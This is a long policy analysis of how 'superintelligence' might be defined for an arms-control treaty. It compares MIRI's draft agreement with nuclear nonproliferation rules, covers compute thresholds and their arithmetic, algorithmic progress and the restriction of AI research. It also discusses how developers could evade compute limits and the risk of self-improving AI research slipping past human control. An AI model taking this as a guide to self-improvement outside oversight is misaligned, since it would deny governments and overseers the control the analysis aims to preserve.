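On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and supervision by a board committee. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord at some length, but none of the quotations defines "super intelligence". The accord covers how companies should develop the technology and treats developing it as legitimate.

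An executive order that Trump signed the same day does give the term a meaning. Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and for now the two mean the same thing (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The existing legal definition of AI is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. It didn't require the White House to publish the proposal, and the White House does not appear to have done so.

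*'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence' Mandate Threat*, Trump announced in late November that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, but did not explain who would have to use it.

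The term has also appeared in diplomacy. Axios reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but China's statement, as reported by The Express Tribune, calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments probably haven't agreed on a definition of superintelligence if they don't use the same name for the dialogue.

The executive order's use of the term could cause confusion. At the signing, Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", and that there would probably be no second place. He would be announcing a bid for dominance if he meant the term in its older sense, but if he was using the new official sense, he may only have meant that the United States should lead in AI. A treaty that banned "super intelligence" as the order uses the term would also ban ordinary software such as spam filters.

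Even people who use "superintelligence" in its older sense disagree about what it covers. When Delaney restates the case for sabotage in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, he takes it to mean a system that exceeds humans in all "strategically important domains". Scher and colleagues at MIRI require an AI to be substantially smarter than humans at *all* cognitive tasks. The definition in the annotated draft on the book's website refers only to what the AI could do to humanity. The table applies each definition to an imaginary AI that is far better than any human at science and hacking but mediocre at most other work.

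| Definition of superintelligence | Does it cover this AI? |
|---|---|
| Vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No |
| Better than humans in all strategically important domains (Delaney) | Depends on which domains are important |
| Substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks (Scher and colleagues) | No |
| Able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity (If Anyone Builds It) | Yes, if it could do this |
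| Better than humans in most fields, or able to destroy or disempower humanity (the bill in Congress) | Only if it meets the second condition |
| The same as "artificial intelligence" in existing law (the executive order) | Yes |

The first answer fits the sabotage proposal poorly. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a country with superhuman AI scientists and engineers could quickly invent overwhelming weapons. Such AIs need not be good at nearly everything, so a country could gain that advantage without building what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls a superintelligence.

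### What the nuclear rules can rely on

The NPT doesn't define "manufacture", but people arguing about the word can still rely on some physical facts. A bomb's fissile material is scarce, hard to make and possible to count. Nuclear material also leaves traces, like the uranium particles found at Iranian sites where work had ended more than fifteen years earlier.

The closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chip, which Hendrycks and colleagues liken to fissile material. The comparison is partly right. Scher and colleagues note that leading developers need thousands of these chips, which are expensive and come from a concentrated supply chain. But the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one, and a forbidden training run is unlikely to leave a telltale trace on them like a uranium particle. Bomb designers can reduce the plutonium they use only to a physical minimum. Nobody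 knows the minimum amount of computing that a superintelligence would need, and better algorithms keep increasing what developers can do with a given amount.

The component reading of Article II depends on governments knowing what a nuclear bomb is, so that they can work out which of its parts have no other use. A similar reading would cover very little in AI, because it is hard to name a part that only a superintelligence needs. Its chips, data and training methods could be the same ones that produce commercial models, perhaps in larger amounts or better combinations. A rule for AI would therefore have to rely more on purpose, or on limits that apply whatever the purpose is.

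A nuclear explosion is also a clear test of success, and other countries can detect it with seismic instruments. Developers can test an AI on examinations and practical tasks, but they have no agreed score for superintelligence. If the word means an AI that could destroy humanity, the only conclusive test would be too dangerous to run. MIRI adds that a model's abilities can improve considerably after its main training, through further adjustment or better tools, so a model that was below the threshold when inspectors examined it might later cross it.

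An AI company may be unable to predict whether its next model will be able to automate AI research. Iran's engineers, by contrast, presumably knew whether their explosives were for a warhead, whatever Iran later told the IAEA. This uncertainty about AI weakens any definition of a bid that requires intent, and it is the best argument for including something like MIRI's "materially advance" clause.

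*Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, helps explain why these differences matter for a treaty. It argues that nearly all technology is dual-use to some degree, and that this alone does not prevent arms control. The prospects for an agreement depend more on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into a country's armed forces and economy. When the uses are easy to tell apart, inspectors can check compliance without seeing much. Governments are least likely to agree when the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely integrated, because inspectors then need closer access, which exposes many other secrets.

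AI seems to be close to this worst case. The difference between a commercial training run and a bid for superintelligence may lie in the code, the data or the plans for the next model, none of which is visible by satellite. Banks, hospitals and armies may also use the same models. MIRI's annotated draft includes measures meant to address both problems. Developers would have to give the agency all the code for training runs above a certain size, and supervised access to the data. Governments would have to gather most AI chips in declared sites, away from other kinds of computer where possible, which would separate the technology a little from everything around it.

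The drawback would be the exposure that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, and AI Frontiers warns that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to separate from stealing its methods. Iran refused to discuss its explosives modelling with the IAEA, saying it concerned conventional weapons. American and Chinese AI companies could make a similar objection about their training code, often truthfully.

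## Can the size of a training run mark the line?

A limit on the size of training runs would avoid much of the difficulty of proving purpose. Inspectors could apply it by finding out which chips a developer used and for how long, without having to establish the developer's intent. MIRI's draft agreement relies heavily on such limits. They would be useful, but exceeding one is weak evidence of a bid for superintelligence. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about twenty times as much computation as the proposed limit allows, and it was not a superintelligence. A fixed limit also becomes less effective as developers learn to do more with the same computation, and estimates of how fast this happens differ enormously.

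### Estimating the size of a run

Developers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. A language model consists largely of adjustable numbers called parameters, and developers train it on text divided into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. This gives a simple estimate:

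training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times MIRI's limit of 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros). To stay within the limit, the developer would have to stop after about 2.4 trillion tokens or train a smaller model.

The estimate is rough. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only that fraction. The formula also omits some of the computation in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and the training process rewards the successful attempts.

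An inspector can check the result against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, their running time and their utilisation, the share of top speed they reach in practice. MIRI's draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 of these chips perform about 6.3 × 10^15 operations per second. They would reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would take them more than 31 years, but 10,000 H100s could do it in 18 days.

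Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which double the chip's speed. On those assumptions, 16 chips reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, so a patient violator might need much less than five years. The draft at least prevents developers from lowering their count by changing the number format, because they must report the operations they performed or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

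### The limits in MIRI's draft

Articles II and IV of the draft ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The limit for post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, is 10^23 FLOP. Runs up to 10^22 FLOP need no approval. Developers must report any larger run before it starts, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing. These larger runs may use only techniques on an approved list, and the agency can pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities.

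An earlier version of the draft, *Article IV* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, let the developer go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. Under the newer version, silence no longer counts as approval, so either the United States or China could stop the other's run by refusing to sign.

The stricter limit on post-training is mainly for models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download many of these, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but it could try to stop people from improving them substantially. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would still allow a lot of further training, about 240 billion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter model.

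The draft also requires governments to place any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility, where inspectors can monitor its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. A lower limit would give more protection but would be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100, including those just above their own limit of 16, to be quite difficult to find.

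They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit the computation used in training instead. They describe their numbers as guesses. They chose 10^24 floating-point operations because they expect models below that size to be safe with current methods, and because it leaves some room for those methods to improve. DeepSeek-V3, which they consider close to the best models of August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24.

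The number is therefore a safety margin, not a claim that superintelligence begins there. Arms control treaties have used such numbers before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A 160-kiloton test would have broken that treaty even though it would have been the same kind of explosion as a 140-kiloton test.

### Bans and duties

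Miotti (2023) proposed a ban at 10^24 FLOP before MIRI's draft did, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, and also proposed that governments regulate systems above 10^21 FLOP. His draft treaty would prohibit developing, possessing or using systems above the cap. Its general obligations make no exception for systems that already existed, so GPT-4 would have been illegal. MIRI's draft, by contrast, would let people continue to run existing models.

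Miotti bans human-level AI and superintelligence in a separate clause from his cap, so a government could break the cap without being accused of attempting superintelligence. MIRI's draft instead treats anyone who exceeds its limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence.

Existing laws use higher thresholds and attach milder consequences to them. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to be among the most capable and to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks (European Commission, *General FAQ*). California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires written safety frameworks and reports of safety incidents (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*).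 Its strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million (National Law Review).

| Training FLOP | Rule | What happens above this amount |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Miotti's treaty | Developers must show that they follow safety regulations |
| 10^22 | MIRI's draft | Inspectors must approve and may monitor the run |
| 10^23 | MIRI's draft | Ban on post-training |
| 10^23 | EU guidelines | Developers of models that generate text, speech, images or video usually have to document them |
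| 10^24 | Miotti's treaty and MIRI's draft | Ban on training |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | Developers must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | Developers must write safety frameworks and report incidents |

GPT-4 was trained with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, by outside estimates. That is above the EU's threshold and far above the limit in MIRI's draft, but too little for California's law to apply. The drafters chose different numbers partly because they wanted different consequences for a developer who exceeded them, not because they disagreed about where superintelligence begins.

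A rough measure is easier to accept when its errors have minor consequences. If the EU misjudges a harmless model, the developer has to run some unnecessary tests, but the same mistake under MIRI's draft deprives the world of a useful product, and other governments may treat the developer's country as a threat. MIRI's fear of missing a dangerous model is a good reason for a low limit, but not for presuming that everyone who exceeds it wants superintelligence.

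Under the EU's rules, a developer above 10^25 can argue that its model is less capable than the presumption suggests, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a smaller model that is unusually capable. California's law is less flexible. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed the bill by excluding models below the compute threshold, and a state department may only recommend changes to its scope.

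### Comparing compute with fissile material

The IAEA also uses numbers to decide what deserves attention. It defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot exclude "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device". The amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors plan their work so that they would notice in time if a country diverted that much.

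Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, explains that these numbers are not the minimum needed for a bomb, though people often describe them that way. He adds that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier proposal to cut the IAEA's figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth. Cost is one obstacle to such cuts. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

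A significant quantity is a convention, like MIRI's 10^24, but physics limits how wrong it can become, because the minimum amount of material a bomb needs does not fall every year. The IAEA's figures for uranium have not changed since 1980. Nobody could set a compute limit now and expect it to mean the same thing in the 2070s.

Nuclear material and computing clusters also differ in how quickly someone could misuse them. The IAEA estimates that a country with all the necessary equipment would need 7 to 10 days to turn highly enriched uranium metal into finished bomb parts, and 3 to 12 months if it started with low-enriched uranium. At 40 per cent utilisation, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. Weekly inspections would come much too late, which is one reason MIRI's draft calls for continuous monitoring of large clusters.

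A significant quantity also carries less legal weight than MIRI's limit. A country may lawfully hold many times that amount under safeguards, and doing so does not mean it is making a bomb. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent contained roughly ten significant quantities, which was a reason to watch Iran closely but did not show what it planned to do with the uranium.

### How quickly a compute limit weakens

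Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, a trend known as algorithmic progress, but they disagree about how fast this is happening. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated the computation needed falls by a factor of roughly 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models by their test scores, gives a central estimate of 6, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. A second method in the same paper gives about 9, with a range of 3 to 40. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

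Small differences in the yearly rate make a very large difference to the computation needed within a few years. The table shows how much computation it would take three years from now to produce the abilities that a run of 10^24 FLOP can produce today. Scher and colleagues use a rate of three. A rate of 16 is high but well within the published ranges.

| Reduction each year | Reduction over three years | FLOP then needed | Time on 16 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation |
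|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 27 times | 3.7 × 10^22 | 68 days |
| 6 times | 216 times | 4.6 × 10^21 | 8 days |
| 16 times | 4,096 times | 2.4 × 10^20 | 11 hours |

If the computation needed for such a run fell by a factor of three each year, the run would still be large enough to need inspectors' approval under MIRI's draft. If it fell by a factor of six or 16 each year, the run would have dropped below 10^22 operations, and a developer could carry it out without telling anyone. At the fastest of these rates, a home computer with a tenth of an H100's speed could do the arithmetic in about ten weeks, though it might not have enough memory.

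A ban that stops almost every interesting model when it begins could allow very capable ones three years later. At the slowest of these rates, a run just below the limit would by then produce roughly what 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP produces today, which is more than GPT-4 used. At 16 times a year, it would match a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP today, or 40 times California's threshold.

These projections assume that progress continues at its past rate, which it may not do under a ban. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that researchers need computation to develop and test new methods, so limiting it may slow them down. The estimates of past progress are also open to doubt. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that some improvements save much more computation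 in large runs than in small ones. Since runs were growing by about four times a year, some of what looked like steady progress over time may have come from their increasing size. If so, developers limited to small runs would gain less from the same discoveries, and the ban would weaken more slowly than the table suggests.

Progress could also come in a jump. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An agency that adjusted its limits at the average rate would have little warning of another such invention.

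Both draft treaties provide for changing the limits. Miotti's requires the parties to review his cap at least once a year, because he expects dangerous systems to need less computation over time. MIRI's allows emergency changes and lets the agency test new models to see whether the limits are still low enough. But lowering the limit on training also means monitoring smaller clusters, which are harder to find. Barnett thinks this kind of control would probably be infeasible if dangerous training ever became possible on an ordinary home computer. The limit can therefore delay dangerous training, perhaps for a long time, but how long depends on how quickly the computation required falls, which nobody has measured well.

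### What a training limit misses

A model can also become more capable after training if its users let it use more computation for each answer. "Reasoning" models use this inference-time computation to work through hard problems. Two models trained with the same number of FLOP may therefore pose quite different risks. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing threshold rules it reviews bases a duty on inference-time computation.

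*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes combining the logarithms of training and inference computation in a single weighted score. The score would describe a model's abilities better than training computation alone, but it would be hard to use as a legal limit. A regulator can estimate training computation before a run begins, but users decide later how much inference computation to spend, and the amount may vary with each question.

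The other proposed reply is to monitor the chips that run models. Barnett observes that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so controlling its use would be much more intrusive than controlling its training. He adds that if dangerous abilities required a great deal of inference computation, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be monitoring those. Monitoring large clusters wouldn't help, though, if a model were dangerous even with little inference computation.

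Distillation creates a different gap, because a developer can use a large model's outputs to train a smaller one, which gains some of the large model's abilities with much less computation. The EU counts the computation used to train the original model as well as the computation used for the distillation, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). This is sensible when the consequence is a duty to document the model. In MIRI's draft, the same rule would put any model distilled from GPT-4 over the limit before its training began, however small and harmless it was. Inspectors would also have to know where the training data came from. They could examine the data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, but nobody would check smaller runs.

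Someone might also divide a run among several clusters, each too small for inspectors to monitor. To make this harder, Scher and colleagues now limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. The earlier definition in *Article II* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website mentioned only speed. Barnett's other suggestions include allowing only smaller clusters, asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, and using intelligence agencies. He accepts that a competent violator might get around the internet providers. Using intelligence agencies is probably the most realistic option against a government, but part of the job would again fall to agencies whose judgements about Iran other countries could not check.

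A developer could also divide the work over time. The EU and California count a model's cumulative computation, and California includes later modifications. MIRI's draft sets its limits for each training run and is unclear about whether successive runs on the same model count together. Inspectors could refuse to approve a suspicious series of larger runs, but a cumulative count would remove the doubt.

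*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Sara Hooker, who considers fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her criticism is strongest against a number written permanently into law and weaker against one that an agency can change, especially if the agency also looks at other evidence. These gaps show that a small run may be dangerous, but they don't give governments a reason to ignore large ones, which still produce many of the most capable models and are the easiest to find.

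### From a large run to a bid

The obvious supplement is to test what a model can do, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends because compute is only an indirect measure of risk. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors could also ask for copies of a model during training. The agency could lower its limits if a small model did unexpectedly well, and it might make an exception for a large model that could only predict the weather.

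Tests can miss abilities that a model gains later, and nobody can run them before training, when a compute limit is useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes using compute thresholds this way in domestic regulation, where a planned run above the threshold can trigger an audit or risk assessment before it starts.

The amount of computation used in training cannot show what a developer is trying to do. It is real evidence of a model's abilities but much weaker evidence of the developer's aim, since a purely commercial run can be as large as one aimed at superintelligence. The EU's presumption is therefore easier to defend than MIRI's, because it concerns a model's abilities, while the one in MIRI's draft concerns the developer's aim.

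If training above 10^24 FLOP were enough to identify a bid for superintelligence, OpenAI would have made one with GPT-4 by early 2023, and the developers of dozens of other models would have done so by 2025. MIRI counts about 30 models even above 10^25 FLOP. Some of these developers may have wanted superintelligence, but the size of their training runs would not distinguish them from those that did not. A definition that covered them all would be of little use to a government deciding which project, if any, justified sanctions or an attack.

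A developer that trained a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2023 broke no rule and had no reason to hide it. If MIRI's draft treaty were in force, a developer would have to do this without approval, and either deceive the inspectors or use chips that its government had failed to declare. That would be a serious violation even if the company only wanted a better product, and inspectors would have good grounds to demand the code, the data and the model. The limit is best used as a rule that governments can enforce whatever the developer's intent, and as a reason to investigate. To call the run a bid for superintelligence, they would need to learn what the model could do and what its developer planned to do next.

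## Which AI research should count as a bid?

MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training, because better algorithms would otherwise keep weakening its compute limits. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary. They worry that someone might find an alternative to today's training methods that needs far fewer chips from the start.

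Research is also harder to detect than a large training run. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project might need a much bigger cluster to find out which of its ideas work at scale.

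### Restricted research in MIRI's draft

Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" or undermine verification. It lists four kinds:

- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the computation needed;
- ways to spread training across many sites that would let someone build a superintelligence outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits;
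- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

The list begins with "includes", so the agency could probably restrict other work too. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, remains legal if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities".

An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, has no such exception. It restricts any improvement, however small, in the methods for creating the most advanced models if it makes AI more capable or efficient. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, which could include a diagnostic program built from hand-written rules. The earlier version is easier to apply because a researcher only has to judge whether a result would help, not how much. But it would restrict a lot of harmless work.

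The new agency's Research Controls division would classify restricted research as either controlled or banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They could not carry out banned research or help others with it by funding, teaching or publishing it. They would also have to prevent anyone in their territory from doing it. The draft doesn't specify which of the four kinds are banned or how the division should decide, so two governments could sign it with different ideas of what they had outlawed.

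The division would also interpret the categories, answer questions from researchers and companies, and revise the definitions as AI changed. An AI engineer unsure about a project could ask the division before starting it, whereas no one could have given Iran a binding answer on whether a detonator test counted as "manufacture".

### Checking what researchers do

Under Article IX, each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The earlier *Article IX* on the book's website also let the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts.

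Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. An inspectorate could keep track of 5,000 people, but the inventor of a completely new approach might not be one of them.

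Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance. He expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to work best against secret projects, and automated code reviews to work best at companies that inspectors already know about. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in the code for training runs on monitored chips. Finding one would suggest that somebody had done restricted research, perhaps at a secret site. Such a method is the closest thing in AI to the uranium particles found at Iran's undeclared sites, but inspectors would see it only if the violator used it on a monitored cluster.

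### Is any AI research relevant only to superintelligence?

Foster told the Senate that making components relevant only to a nuclear explosive would count as manufacture. By analogy, AI research would count as a bid if it were useful only for building a superintelligence. It is hard to find any research that meets this test.

A more efficient training method clearly doesn't count as a bid. It could make either a hospital's model or a superintelligence cheaper to train, so it is dual-use, like a centrifuge. Article VIII restricts such a method only if it greatly improves a model's abilities or saves a great deal of computation, which its inventor may not know in advance. The inventor may not know even after an experiment, because some methods save far more computation in large runs than in small ones.

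Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, doesn't meet the test either. Researchers often do it mainly for safety, because developers cannot reliably explain why a model behaves as it does. But someone who learns how a model solves problems may also see how to train a better one. Article VIII neither lists nor exempts interpretability, and the exception for specific applications does not obviously cover the study of general-purpose models. The work would probably be legal until it produced a much better training method, which the researcher would then have to report as an accidental discovery. Asking about the researcher's purpose would not help much, because a sincere safety researcher could make the same discovery.

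A narrow scientific model, such as one that predicts the weather or the shapes of proteins, is the easiest case. Building one is not a step needed only for superintelligence, and the draft encourages this kind of work. However, the draft's examples of permitted applications include "scientific discovery", which could also describe an AI that plans and runs experiments in every field, the kind of system Hendrycks and Khoja fear. The draft would no longer protect such a system if it advanced general cognitive abilities, but somebody would have to decide when it had done so.

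Agents that carry out AI research, meaning systems that can propose an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the results, come closest to meeting the test. But they are not a separate technology from the coding models that companies sell to ordinary programmers. One of the 25 AI researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that a model that is very good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research.

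Using these agents to design a more capable general-purpose successor is much more specific to a bid for superintelligence than building them is, although the successor might still be a commercial product. It is more like multipoint initiation in the Iran case, which has a few uses besides nuclear weapons, than like a part that only a bomb needs.

A strict component reading would therefore treat none of the four as a bid. Neither version of Article VIII mentions research by AI agents as a separate category, so their work would be restricted if the same work by a person would be. Scher suggests stricter rules for the models themselves. An agreement might cap code at 5 per cent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. He concedes that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

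### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a measure of its own automation in September 2026. The measure uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where no human is involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as AI "leading", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

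According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work, including that 26 per cent, was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records that outsiders cannot check. The share of work that AI leads may also overstate its share of progress, because AI may lead the easier tasks. Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude wrote most of its code, but The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* notes that human review then became the bottleneck.

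METR, a Californian non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after Anthropic gave it access to internal data and staff. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

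Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that that estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method used to analyse the test scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers cannot fully check the conclusion.

Other estimates differ because they measure different things. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. If they were right, most of that gain didn't carry through to the finished models. But staff estimates are weak evidence, and METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had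 eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with its older Opus 4.6. The experiment covered only one task, and because it compared two models, it doesn't show how much faster people worked than they would have without AI.

Progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because researchers used AI as an assistant, but people still controlled the research. The red line Hendrycks and Khoja favour, a rule against "fully autonomous" AI research, would therefore not have applied.

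### Automated research as the equivalent of weaponization

The best argument for treating automated AI research as the nearest equivalent of warhead work is that it could leave other governments little time to respond. The leading AI companies already have large stocks of chips, data and trained models, much as a country that begins weaponization may already have fissile material. If AI could improve itself without waiting for human researchers, a company might get from those stocks to superintelligence quickly.

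*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explains the danger with a "reproduction number", a term usually applied to epidemics. The number compares the gains that AI brings to AI research with the growing difficulty of making further progress. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next round of development if the number is above one, and to a smaller one if it is below. On this account, the critical point depends on the strength of the feedback, not on how intelligent the system has become. A rule based on that point could therefore apply before a superintelligence existed, and governments would not have to agree on what superintelligence means. However, existing tests cannot measure the number.

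Drawing the line here also has a practical reason. A secret project today needs both chips and experts, but Scher expects that once AI is good enough at AI research, such a project will need only chips. Inspectors would then have far fewer people to interview, and fewer people could blow the whistle.

Many researchers share the concern. Field and colleagues report that 20 of their 25 interviewees identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) counts only 14 from a chart in the same study, which is still a majority. But the sample wasn't random, and most of the 182 people invited didn't take part.

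The comparison with weaponization has limits. Warhead research has few civilian uses, while companies now use AI research agents to make ordinary products. The shift to self-improving AI is also gradual. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that AI that helps with research is not yet evidence of sustained self-improvement, and that anyone who claims AI is improving itself should specify how much people are still involved. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says self-improvement may also stall or need rapidly growing resources. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

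Even a company and its chosen reviewer can disagree about whether a line has been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already passed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic wrote that threshold and gave METR unusual access. A rival government would have much less information and more reason to assume the worst.

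Automated research would therefore work better as a trigger for inspection than as proof of a bid. A treaty could require developers to declare when AI leads a substantial share of their work on general-purpose models. The declaration should cover unreleased models because, as *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out, rules that apply only at public release do not address the risks of automated research. A bid would require more, such as AI agents developing one general-purpose model after another with little human direction, especially if the developer had hidden this from inspectors.

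### Objections to restricting research

The most obvious objection to restricting research is that it limits scientific freedom. Governments would have to punish people for asking certain questions, and could not support the teaching or publication of banned work. Scher and colleagues reply that they want the restrictions to be narrow and that there are precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret by default, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA.

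These precedents show that such restrictions are possible, but not that they are wise. The US Supreme Court never decided whether the secrecy rule violates free speech, because in 1979 the government dropped its case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb. The drafters also cite American arms export rules, which held back private work on encryption until 1996. Critics could cite the same rules, since encryption now protects ordinary payments and messages. Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of his 28 mechanisms for political repression. Scher and colleagues answer that a superintelligence controlled by a handful of people would threaten freedom more, but this will persuade only readers who think one could be built fairly soon.

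A ban could also harm safety research, because some companies hope AI will do much of it. Mint reported that in one week in July, Anthropic devoted about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research to safety, but about 12 per cent of its computing power for AI-driven research. Stopping automated research would therefore affect safety work disproportionately, although most of the research stopped would not be about safety. Scher and colleagues reply that early research systems may be unable to solve the hardest safety problems, and that people may be unable to trust the systems' answers. They would prefer a long halt that gives human researchers time.

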